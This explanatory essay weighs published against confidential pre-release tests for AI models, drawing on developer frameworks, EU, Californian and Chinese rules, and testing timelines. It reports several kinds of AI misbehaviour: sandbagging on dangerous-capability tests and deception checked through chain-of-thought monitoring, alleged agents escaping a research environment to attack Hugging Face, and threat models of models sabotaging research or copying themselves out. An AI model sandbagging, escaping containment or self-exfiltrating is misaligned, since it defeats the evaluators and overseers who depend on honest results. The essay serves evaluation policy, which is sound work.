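# Published test suites or confidential evaluations: which should decide whether an AI model is released?

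## What a release test decides and what can be published about it

A general-purpose AI model is a system, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, trained on a very broad body of data and offered for almost any task that people can put into words. Before a new model is released, someone usually tests it for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. A *release gate* is a rule that makes a model's release, or the conditions of its release, depend on the result of such a test. The *developer* is the company or group that trains the model and wants to release it. The *tester* is whoever designs or runs the test, and may be a government body, an outside organization or the developer's own staff.

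People who agree that AI models should have to pass a test before release still disagree about how much of the test anyone should see in advance. Testers can publish everything, including the scenarios and the pass mark, and revise the test from time to time. They can also keep the questions secret so that developers can't prepare models for them, or publish how the test works and hide only the questions. Car and bank regulators have argued about this for longer.

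### From a finished model to a decision

Developers' safety frameworks best show how a release test works. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It defines two danger levels for each, "High" and "Critical". For example, a model reaches High in the first area if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools of 2021 did.

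Nobody can score a model directly against a sentence like that, so OpenAI's staff run automated tests that stand in for the ability it describes. They set a pass mark in advance, the score at which they will suspect that the model has that ability. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. If the scores stay under the mark, the committee may recommend no further action. It may also ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to draw out the dangerous behavior.

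A model that reaches High needs a second document before release, the Safeguards Report, which lists how the harm could occur, the safeguard against each path, and how well each safeguard works. The committee can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose stronger safeguards or different terms, such as access for trusted users only. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may reject the advice. The score is therefore only one input to a judgment that OpenAI calls "holistic", which also weighs how sound the tests were.

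In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on high test scores and expert assessments, it could no longer rule out the Critical level of cyber capability for Astra, a model still in development. Critical means, roughly, that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI did not claim that Astra could do this. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and said that government agencies and outside safety organizations would test the model.

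### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose a developer may release a model only if it scores below a pass mark on a test of dangerous ability. The test leads to the wrong decision when a dangerous model scores below the mark or a safe one scores at or above it. As an invented example, say dangerous models score from 40 to 80 and safe ones from 10 to 55. A mark of 40 blocks every dangerous model, but also the safe ones that score 40 or more. A mark of 56 lets the developer release every safe model, but also the dangerous ones that score 55 or less. Moving the mark between these values makes one error less likely and the other more likely, so reducing both requires a test on which the scores of safe and dangerous models overlap less.

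Releasing a dangerous model and blocking a safe one are not equally harmful. OpenAI built its framework around harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Blocking a safe model deprives users of its benefits, including help finding security flaws for cybersecurity defenders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic has changed its commitments accordingly. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, its early policy promised to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready in time. The current policy promises delay mainly if Anthropic has a very capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon.

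Release tests tend to err toward passing dangerous models, because a tester has days or weeks to find out what a model can do, while users have months and will find better prompts and build better tools around it. For this reason, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to meet new legal duties, treats the result of any one-time test as a lower bound on ability. As a remedy, it describes treating a model as over a threshold whenever the company cannot rule that out. Some safe models will then carry safeguards they do not need, which seems reasonable because releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would be much worse.

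The remedy depends on showing that a model has not crossed a threshold, which is getting harder. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but that confidently saying so required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". The company now concedes in its policy that it cannot specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. This is a problem for anyone who wants all the release criteria published in advance, because nobody yet knows how to write some of them.

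### Tests a developer wants to fail

The tests discussed so far are *dangerous-capability tests*, which measure whether a model can do something harmful, so a high score is bad for the developer. Developers want a high score on a *safeguard test*, which measures whether the model refuses harmful requests or whether the filters and monitors around it stop them.

Capability tests and safeguard tests need different versions of the same model. If an ordinary chatbot declines to explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester can't tell whether it knows how. OpenAI therefore measures capability on a version that almost never refuses, at the most powerful settings and with the best available supporting software. A safeguard test has to examine the protections that real users will meet, including whether a determined user can get around the refusals and whether the monitors catch misuse before it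 reaches a serious scale. OpenAI promises to set a threshold of effectiveness for each safeguard, but its Preparedness Framework doesn't specify how high. A commentary on the framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, approves of the kinds of misuse safeguard listed but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

Developers want a high score on a safeguard test and a low score on a dangerous-capability test, so they are tempted to cheat in different ways. A developer who knows the questions in a safeguard test can train the model to refuse exactly those, which raises the score without improving the protection. If the answers to a dangerous-capability test get into a model's training data, they will tend to raise its score, which the developer does not want. The easy way to cheat on this kind of test is to use weak tools and little effort, or to train the model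 to do badly on the known questions. OpenAI also watches for "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently under test than in real use. An argument for publishing one kind of test may therefore be weak for the other.

### What there is to publish

"Public" and "confidential" are too coarse as labels, because a tester can disclose or withhold five things separately:

- the content, meaning the questions or scenarios, the answer keys and the scoring rule as applied to them;
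- the design, meaning what the test is supposed to measure, how the tester built it, and the evidence that it measures that;
- the pass mark;
- the results for a particular model;
- the reasons for the release decision.

The table sets two complete opposites beside two arrangements that lie between them.

| Arrangement | Content | Design | Pass mark | Results | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
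| Published protocol | Public | Public | Public | Public | Public |
| Public design, hidden questions | Withheld | Public | Public | Public | Public |
| OpenAI's framework | No promise to publish | In outline | In words, not scores | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions |
| Fully confidential test | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |

The Astra announcement fits the third row. It gave the wording of the threshold, the conclusion and the company's response, but no scores or test questions. An outsider could follow the reasoning but not check it.

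It also matters whom the tester keeps information from. A developer that writes its own test knows the questions, even if it hides them from everyone else. Hiding them may keep a recipe for a pathogen off the internet, but it doesn't stop the developer from training toward the test. To prevent that, the tester has to keep the content secret from the developer, but can still publish the results and the reasons in full.

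A developer can also show its full evaluations to only a few people. Anthropic publishes periodic Risk Reports that contain its evaluations, their results and its reasoning. It may redact passages for reasons that include legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and privacy, but it commits to disclosing each redaction and aims to justify it briefly. At least 200 employees see the unredacted final text. When a report covers a model above the company's threshold for automated AI research and the redactions keep readers from judging the report's conclusions, at least one outside reviewer must get a nearly complete copy. The reviewer then publishes an opinion, including on whether the redactions were reasonable. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment, and it picks the reviewers with the approval of a trust that helps oversee the company.

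### Who decides at the end of 2026

Developers mostly decide whether to release their own AI models. At OpenAI, the leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and normally inform the board afterwards. EU law also requires developers to assess and document risks, and the US government reviews some models before release under a framework it has kept secret.

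California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, sets out what AI developers must publish about their risk assessments. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, these large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, and how it reviews those assessments when deciding whether to release a model. By the day it releases a new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact material for reasons such as trade secrets or public safety, but it must describe and justify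 the redactions as far as those reasons permit and keep the full text for five years.

The act prescribes no test, sets no pass mark and gives no official the power to approve or refuse a release. A developer could choose a lenient pass mark, publish it, meet it and comply with the law. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have banned the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. California's legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Another analysis for the Assembly describes SB 53 as much narrower and "very light-touch".

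SB 53's defenders regard its light requirements as deliberate. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence lawmakers lack. Companies design their own risk practices and disclose what supports them, and public bodies check the companies' work. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) endorses mandatory transparency as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The checking is the weak part of this approach, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves write that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

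### Danger before release

All of this assumes that the danger begins when outsiders get access. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, disputed that in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025). It argued that testing before sale suits cars and toys because the main risk falls on the customer, whereas a powerful AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company. Thieves may copy its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run it without the developer's safeguards. Employees may misuse it in secret. The model may also pursue goals that nobody gave it, and sabotage research or try to copy itself out, possibly during training. A developer can end internal use at any time, but the weights remain worth stealing for as long as they exist, so theft is the hardest of these risks to eliminate.

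California sued OpenAI in November, after an incident in July 2026. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) summarizes the charge as developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. It also alleges that, during experiments and training, OpenAI leaves out or removes the protections it builds into public models. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, though OpenAI acknowledges the incident. They point to a problem with capability testing, which needs a model that hardly ever refuses and so creates some of the danger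 it is meant to measure.

Developers and lawmakers have moved partway toward METR's position. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run of that kind. SB 53 counts a model as deployed only when third parties can use it, but it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Those summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law.

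METR still considers testing before release probably necessary, but it also asks for earlier tests, at the latest before a model is widely used inside the company, as well as better security and more openness about how developers make these decisions. A test at release can keep a dangerous model from the public, but it comes too late to prevent anything the model, its developers or anyone who stole it has already done. This limit, which METR identified, applies whether the test questions are public or confidential.

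## The case for publishing test protocols and revising them

A *published protocol* is a test whose scenarios, conditions, scoring and pass mark are public before the tester runs it on a model. The tester revises it from time to time. Supporters think that outsiders should be able to repeat any test that decides whether a model is released, that developers should know in advance what they have to achieve, and that preparing for a good public test makes a model safer.

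### What the protocol contains

The scenarios are the questions or tasks that the tester gives the model. The conditions are everything else about the run, including which version of the model is tested, what tools it can use, how many attempts it gets and which safeguards are switched on. A scoring rule converts the answers into a number, which the tester compares with the pass mark to decide whether the model passes. The protocol also has a revision date, so developers know how long the current version will apply.

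A test can give a different result if the tester changes the conditions, or even just runs it again. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the research organization RAND, cites a test of graduate-level science questions whose results varied over ten runs with the same wording. The paper also criticizes Meta's safety tests of Llama 3, a model that anyone can download. Meta checked whether the model complied with harmful requests but did not account for users removing its safeguards with a little extra training. Readers can spot such a gap if they know the test conditions. To make a test repeatable, Paskov and colleagues want testers to release the questions, the code, the outputs of any step that involves chance, and a record of the hardware, software and prompting methods.

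Revision should keep the test valid as models improve. Some questions become too easy, some turn out to have wrong answers, and some reach the training data of new models, a problem called *contamination*. The tester retires those questions, adds new ones and gives the new edition a version number. Paskov and colleagues warn that rigid standards could do harm in such a young field, and propose a taskforce of independent researchers to keep the EU's standards up to date. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research center, suggests updating safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) about every six months, with a group of experts phasing tests in and out. The drawback of frequent revision is that scores from different editions are not comparable unless the tester also runs older models on the new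 one.

### Results that outsiders can check

In November 2024, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues released *HELM Safety*, a Stanford project that ran 24 prominent models through five public safety tests. The largest has 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social bias, and the smallest has 100 prompts that any model should refuse. Another mixes safe and unsafe prompts so a model can't do well by refusing everything.

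The Stanford researchers also checked which results model developers or test creators had already reported. Of the 120 combinations of model and test, only 17 had a full, current result. Thirteen of the 24 models had no result on any of the five tests, not even for an earlier version. Developers who reported safety results had mostly chosen their own narrow sets of tests, so readers could not compare one company's model with another's.

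Testing by outside organizations had not solved the problem. The UK's AI Safety Institute had published results for five models without naming them. METR and other organizations had tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release, but Kaiyom and colleagues objected that "the broader community cannot corroborate the results of these evaluations". On this view, such results are weak evidence, however competent the tester, though the objection doesn't show that any of them were wrong. HELM Safety was also easier to publish safely than most release tests, because it covered harms such as fraud, harassment and discrimination, and a published prompt that asks for an insult, for example, doesn't put anyone in danger.

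*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, a position paper from April 2026, argues that testers should by default publish every question, the test conditions, each model's response and the score for that response. Publishing only total scores can hide bad questions. To find them, the researchers measured how well models' scores on each question correlated with their scores on the rest of the test. A correlation near 1 means that strong models tend to get the question right and weak ones get it wrong, while a correlation near zero or below suggests that the question is ambiguous or has the wrong answer in the key.

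The analysis covered 66 models' answers to 567 questions from MMLU, a widely used exam of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.84 for one question but near zero or negative for others, and some models that did well on the rest of the exam did worse on those questions.

A second analysis found a flaw in a whole test. One part of bAbI, an older set of reasoning exercises, is meant to measure simple deduction. A typical question states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. When researchers grouped the questions by which models got them right, all 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The scores therefore partly reflected which animal a model tended to name. A release test with a flaw like this could block or clear a model for reasons unrelated to danger,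 and anyone who saw only the total score would miss the flaw.

The researchers have built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. Testers already have the responses after running a test, so publishing them takes some formatting and checking but no new runs.

Publishing the questions does make contamination easier. The paper argues that developers can filter test questions out of their training data only if they know them, and that outsiders can use the published responses to investigate suspected cheating. The proposal also allows hidden subsets of questions, access for verified researchers only, and publication after an embargo, so it is compatible with hiding the questions until the release decision is over. It applies only where publication is legal and ethical, which would probably exclude much of a bioweapons test.

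### Preparing for a known standard

Developers also have reasons to want a published protocol. They can run the test themselves during training and fix problems before they have spent most of the money, and they can challenge a tester who departs from the rules. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for AI developers wanted regular updates, such as every two years, to make the rules more predictable. Their statement is in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of part of the code. Small companies may benefit most, because shared tests and software spare them the cost of building their own. Paskov and colleagues expect this to reduce the advantage that costly regulation gives large firms.

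Supporters of published tests consider it legitimate for developers to prepare for them. Suppose a safeguard test covers requests for help with fraud, including disguised requests and requests spread over a long conversation. A developer who trains the model to refuse nearly all of them has made it harder to use for fraud, much as a car maker who designs for a known crash test may build a safer car. But if the test covers only a few of the ways people would really ask, the developer may have taught the model to recognize only those.

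The argument is weaker for dangerous-capability tests. A developer can prepare honestly, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data, which should reduce the ability itself. But it's easier to train the model to do badly on the published tasks. The protocol therefore has to specify how hard the tester will try to bring out the ability, including by training the model further. Paskov and colleagues also want assurance that developers have not used the test data to build the model. This is compatible with letting developers prepare only if they work on the kind of harm being tested and don't use the actual questions.

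### What the EU requires and who sees it

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them under standardized protocols. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to comply. The code is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies only to models that may pose "systemic risk", such as risks from weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission could start enforcing them a year later.

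The code standardizes the procedure but not the tests. Developers must use evaluations that are at least state of the art, but can choose methods such as question sets, simulated tasks, attacks by human testers and studies of how much a model helps people. Each developer defines its own measurable levels of risk, explains why its criteria make the risk acceptable, and adds a safety margin. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Two developers can therefore follow the code with different tests and release criteria, so their results are still hard to compare, which is the problem HELM Safety set out to solve.

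The code also requires evaluations to be reproducible. A developer can show this through peer review or replication by outsiders, or by securely giving enough data, code and documentation to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. An evaluation can therefore count as reproducible even if only the regulator can repeat it.

Developers normally send the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, though the office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days. The report contains all the relevant test results, descriptions of the tasks, the scoring and the conditions, and a detailed justification for release. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. Developers may redact the report only where national security laws require it.

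The public gets much less. Samwald and colleagues ask developers to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary of a report describes the results and safeguards at a high level. Developers may remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. An official may learn from five samples what a test was like, but five are far too few for the kind of analysis that exposed the flaw in bAbI, which needs many models' answers to every question.

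The code also requires developers to involve outside evaluators before release, unless the model is no riskier than one already accepted or the developer can't find anyone qualified. After release, the developer must usually give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and can't normally delay their findings by more than 30 business days. This later access comes close to what supporters of public testing want, but it comes too late to inform the original release decision.

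### What China publishes

China's published standards set figures that the EU code leaves to developers. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, specifies how many test questions companies should prepare, how many they should sample and what score they should reach. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, has the same figures and took effect on November 1, 2025.

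| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that test for harmful content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Companies are expected to update the banks at least once a month. The figures don't all have the same force. The 2025 standard includes the 90% mark in its main requirements but puts the sizes of the banks and the two refusal rates in an appendix of reference methods. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* describes the standard as not legally binding, though it may become binding in practice.

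The first bank covers 31 types of risk. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert the state, and nine concern discrimination. The rest are commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. The 2024 document also directed companies to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons, but it set no pass mark for them. The Chinese figures therefore show that a government can publish a pass mark for what a chatbot says, but not that it could do so for dangerous capabilities.

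Because the sampling rule and the pass mark are public, anyone can calculate how often the test will give the wrong result. Suppose a company draws 1,000 questions at random from a very large bank. A model that would answer 88% of the bank acceptably should fail but will pass about 3% of the time, while a model at 92% should pass but will fail about 1% of the time. If the company with the weaker model draws ten separate samples and reports the best result, its chance of passing rises to nearly one in four, so a good protocol should also fix the number of attempts.

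The standard doesn't publish the questions. Each company builds its own question banks, and according to TC260 it may run the assessment itself or hire an agency. A company could therefore meet every published figure by using easy questions. The 2025 standard also suggests that companies improve the model with a bank of risky questions and then retest it, as the argument for preparation recommends. That passage doesn't require companies to keep the training questions out of the final assessment.

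ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* reports that regulators also test models directly, in several rounds, before registering them. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, citing the *Financial Times*, describes models answering a series of questions from the internet regulator, many about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping. None of these accounts mentions a public list of the regulator's questions, so companies probably face some they have not seen. If so, China combines a published standard with a confidential test.

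### When developers fix only what is on the list

The main objection to a published protocol is that developers will fix only the problems it tests for. Vanschoren, who wants standardized safety tests, concedes that unchanging tests may miss unforeseen harms and that skilled attackers may get around them.

Supporters can answer that the list need not be short or fixed. A protocol can describe a broad family of scenarios, such as a novice trying to break into a company network with common tools, and the tester can write new cases from that description for each model. Developers would know what kind of ability or safeguard the test measures, but they could not memorize the cases. The protocol can also set aside time for open-ended testing, which the EU code requires to find unexpected behavior. For this work, testers can publish only the time, staff and access involved, not what they will try.

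Each revision can then add the failures that outside testers and real incidents have exposed. This works well for harms that change slowly, such as discriminatory answers. It works less well for hacking, where a new model may have abilities that nobody thought to test for in the last edition. Even ordinary exams become outdated quickly. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* examined 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a version of MMLU designed to be harder, and found that a substantial share were already very easy for models released after June 2024. The EU drafters' example of an update every two years may suit rules about procedure, but it would be much too slow for a list of questions. Vanschoren's six months is more realistic, though developers could still train for months against a fixed set of questions.

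Some supporters of published tests already accept that revising them is not enough. AILuminate, a test suite from the industry group MLCommons that Vanschoren describes, covers 12 types of hazard and mixes public prompts with private ones to prevent gaming. Many models still fail more than 10% of it.

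## The case for keeping pre-release tests confidential

Some people would go further than AILuminate and keep every question private. In a *confidential test*, the tester withholds the content, and sometimes also the design and the results, from the developer, the public or both. Supporters argue that developers can't train a model for questions they have never seen, and that publishing some questions would help attackers. They add that developers will give access to an unreleased model only to testers who promise confidentiality.

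### Questions the developer has not seen

A test contains a small sample of what people might ask a model to do, and the tester uses the score to estimate how the model would do on the rest. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published in July 2026, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On other questions of the same kind, it would probably score between 74% and 89%. That estimate is useless if the developer trained the model on those 100 questions, because the model may do far worse on others.

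Withholding a few questions may not be enough. The institute warns that developers can use the published ones to generate many similar questions and train on those. It thinks testers have to withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce the problem substantially, though they still disagree about how much to withhold.

Secrecy also makes it harder to train a model to fail a dangerous-capability test. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, raised the possibility of such manipulation in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. A developer who doesn't know the tasks would have to weaken the model's abilities across the whole area being tested, which would make the model safer. UK AISI had already said in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) that it keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation.

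Developers accept at least part of this argument. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI advises outside testers to prefer private or newly built tasks where possible.

METR's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026 included a variant of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a popular public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Mythos 5.1 did much better than two earlier Claude models. But in findings quoted in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), METR considered it plausible that training had specifically optimized the models for similar tasks. The result may therefore overstate how good Mythos 5.1 is at AI research in general.

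### Questions that would help an attacker

A thorough test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon may have to include correct instructions for building one. The Canadian AI Safety Institute favors openness by default, but lists three kinds of material that testers may withhold:

- data sets with dangerous contents, such as detailed questions and answers about weapons or cyberattacks;
- findings from attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which attackers could use as instructions;
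- test questions that would end up in the training data of later models.

For dangerous data sets, the institute wants testers to publish a general description of the questions, how they built and validated them, and possibly some invented examples.

Some questions in hacking tests could help real attackers. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test. Models would have to find and exploit serious flaws that nobody has made public. Canal said that building the test responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Publishing those questions would give away the information these governments pay for.

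MLCommons, the group behind AILuminate, explained in October 2026 how it decides what to publish about a more sensitive test. The test measures how much more often models give unsafe answers when users try to bypass the models' safeguards with specially written prompts, called *jailbreaks*. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) treat every decision to publish as irreversible, because nobody can take back a published result. They also judge each item by the worst harm that could realistically follow, even if the typical harm would be small.

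For each type of harm, they considered how severe, widespread, and reversible it could be. They also asked whether the material has a lawful use, how skilled the likely attackers are, and whether attackers mainly lack information or physical resources. They scrutinized weapons of mass destruction closely because the worst outcomes are catastrophic and depend on specialized knowledge. For these weapons, MLCommons doesn't expect to publish anything more detailed than the average across all the models it tested.

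This reasoning applies to results as well as questions. MLCommons publishes an overall grade for each of the eight models but not their scores on each type of harm. Those scores could show an attacker which model to choose. Anyone can download these eight models, so their developers can't fix the copies already in use.

Some results are kept confidential because they are not yet precise enough to publish. Maple and colleagues had only 24 starting prompts for each type of harm, and their automated graders still made more errors than they wanted, so they decided not to publish such sensitive scores until they could attach proper margins of error. Child-safety experts told them that separate results for each model on child sexual exploitation would help organizations that respond to it, and MLCommons expects to publish those later.

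Developers may still need some of the dangerous information to fix their models. The Canadian institute therefore suggests different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers. Maple and colleagues would tell developers in general terms how their safeguards failed but withhold the test prompts. The risks of helping attackers and of developers training for the test give testers little reason to hide the pass mark.

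### What developers share only in private

Good testing requires material that developers don't release. UK AISI wants the version of the model that the public will get and a "helpful-only" version trained to answer every request. It also asks to switch safeguards on and off, train the model further, talk to the company's technical staff and see the results of the company's internal tests. Competitors could learn from much of this, and criminals could misuse the helpful-only version.

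OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models, versions with fewer safeguards, and some of its own test results. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), several testers could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. They used it to look for sandbagging and other deception that might not be visible in the answers alone. OpenAI requires testers to sign nondisclosure agreements before giving them this access.

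METR's work on Mythos 5.1 depended heavily on private information. Anthropic gave METR the model's scores on 212 tests, written answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an employee who tracks AI research. Another source, which METR said it could not disclose, made it more confident about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Readers can't tell how much weight that source deserves, but METR could not have used it after promising to publish all its evidence.

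Governments hold sensitive information about attack methods and the groups that might use them, which a tester may need to work out how an attack might happen. UK AISI says that state testers are uniquely able to use such information, which is also an argument for the classified tests in the United States.

### From the agreement to the published summary

Before it receives the model, UK AISI designs and reviews its experiments and drafts the report, including the kinds of claims it expects to make. The plan covers the tasks, the scoring and the rules for drawing out the model's abilities, though testers can still adjust the exact prompts later. Planning ahead saves time once the model arrives. It should also make it harder to choose convenient methods after seeing the results, although outsiders cannot compare the plan with what the testers did.

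OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. The information they make confidential includes unreleased models, the models' outputs, the tester's own work and the terms of the contract. Testers may use their work for noncommercial research but need OpenAI's written approval before publishing it. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the result. UK AISI, which has its own secrets to protect as a tester, asks developers to guarantee that they will not record the questions it uses.

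Next, the developer supplies the model, often in several versions. OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside testers of o3 had received early versions and the final release candidates. An early version gives testers more time but may behave differently from the one the public gets. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on similar models that are available earlier, but it doesn't yet know how similar they would have to be.

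In the plan that UK AISI described in 2024, testing gets more intensive if the first results are worrying:

| Level | What testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checks and a report |
| Standard | Work by hand to draw out abilities, new attempts to break safeguards, some expert testing | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Extensive expert testing, sometimes studies of how much the model helps people | Several weeks |

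The light tests can miss a model's best performance, and UK AISI doesn't yet know how well they predict the results of the slower tests. A model that passes the light tests may therefore never get the slower ones that would have exposed a danger.

The tester then reports to the developer, who can strengthen the safeguards before release. If the tester wants to publish, OpenAI first reviews the text for confidentiality and accuracy, which gives it a say over what the public learns. Developers usually summarize the results in the system card, a document they publish at release about the model's abilities and risks. METR and others have published their own longer reports after OpenAI's review. UK AISI publishes only selected results.

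Published findings can be useful without being dangerous. OpenAI reports in its playbook that UK AISI's experts found a single method that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. Readers learn that the safeguards failed but don't get the prompts.

The tester still doesn't decide whether a model is released. UK AISI describes its role as "a secondary check". It doesn't call any model "safe", and it disclaims responsibility for what developers do with its findings. A government could make passing such a test a condition of release, but it would then have to decide what happens when the tester runs out of time.

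### How much time testers get

Miclchen's blog post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects access times from system cards and testers' reports. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual figures may contain errors. METR confirms in its report that it received GPT-5 four weeks before release. The last row of the table comes directly from Anthropic's system card.

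| Model | Release | Tester | Documented time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organization | 8 days |
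| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

The EU's code of practice considers at least 20 business days of testing appropriate for most systemic risks and test methods. Of these models, only GPT-5 reached a tester that long before its release. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which it estimates is enough for automated tests at most. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also received Opus 4.6 but gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop.

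These figures may not be typical, since many developers and testers don't disclose their times. But in July 2026 some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, sometimes days instead of weeks. Several testers often have to share one capped connection to the model, so they can't run large tests in the time they have. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said this happens because companies aren't required to give access.

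A short testing period weakens a confidential test more than a published one. A developer can run a published test throughout training, and outsiders can repeat it after release. The few people who know a confidential test's questions have to do all the work before release, in the time the developer allows.

### Checking a test that outsiders cannot see

Stanford's HELM Safety objected that other researchers could not corroborate the results of private tests. Supporters of confidential testing reply that testers can publish enough for readers to judge a result, let vetted reviewers see the rest, and have more than one organization test the same model.

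The Canadian institute wants testers to publish, at a minimum, the test's purpose and methods, the exact model and settings, the statistical uncertainty and other limits, and any conflicts of interest. An example in OpenAI's playbook shows why such details matter. METR estimated how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete, measured by the time a person would need. The estimate fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after reviewers excluded the cases in which the model had exploited a shortcut instead of doing the work. Readers can see how much the result depends on that correction without seeing any of the tasks, but they have to trust that METR found the right cases.

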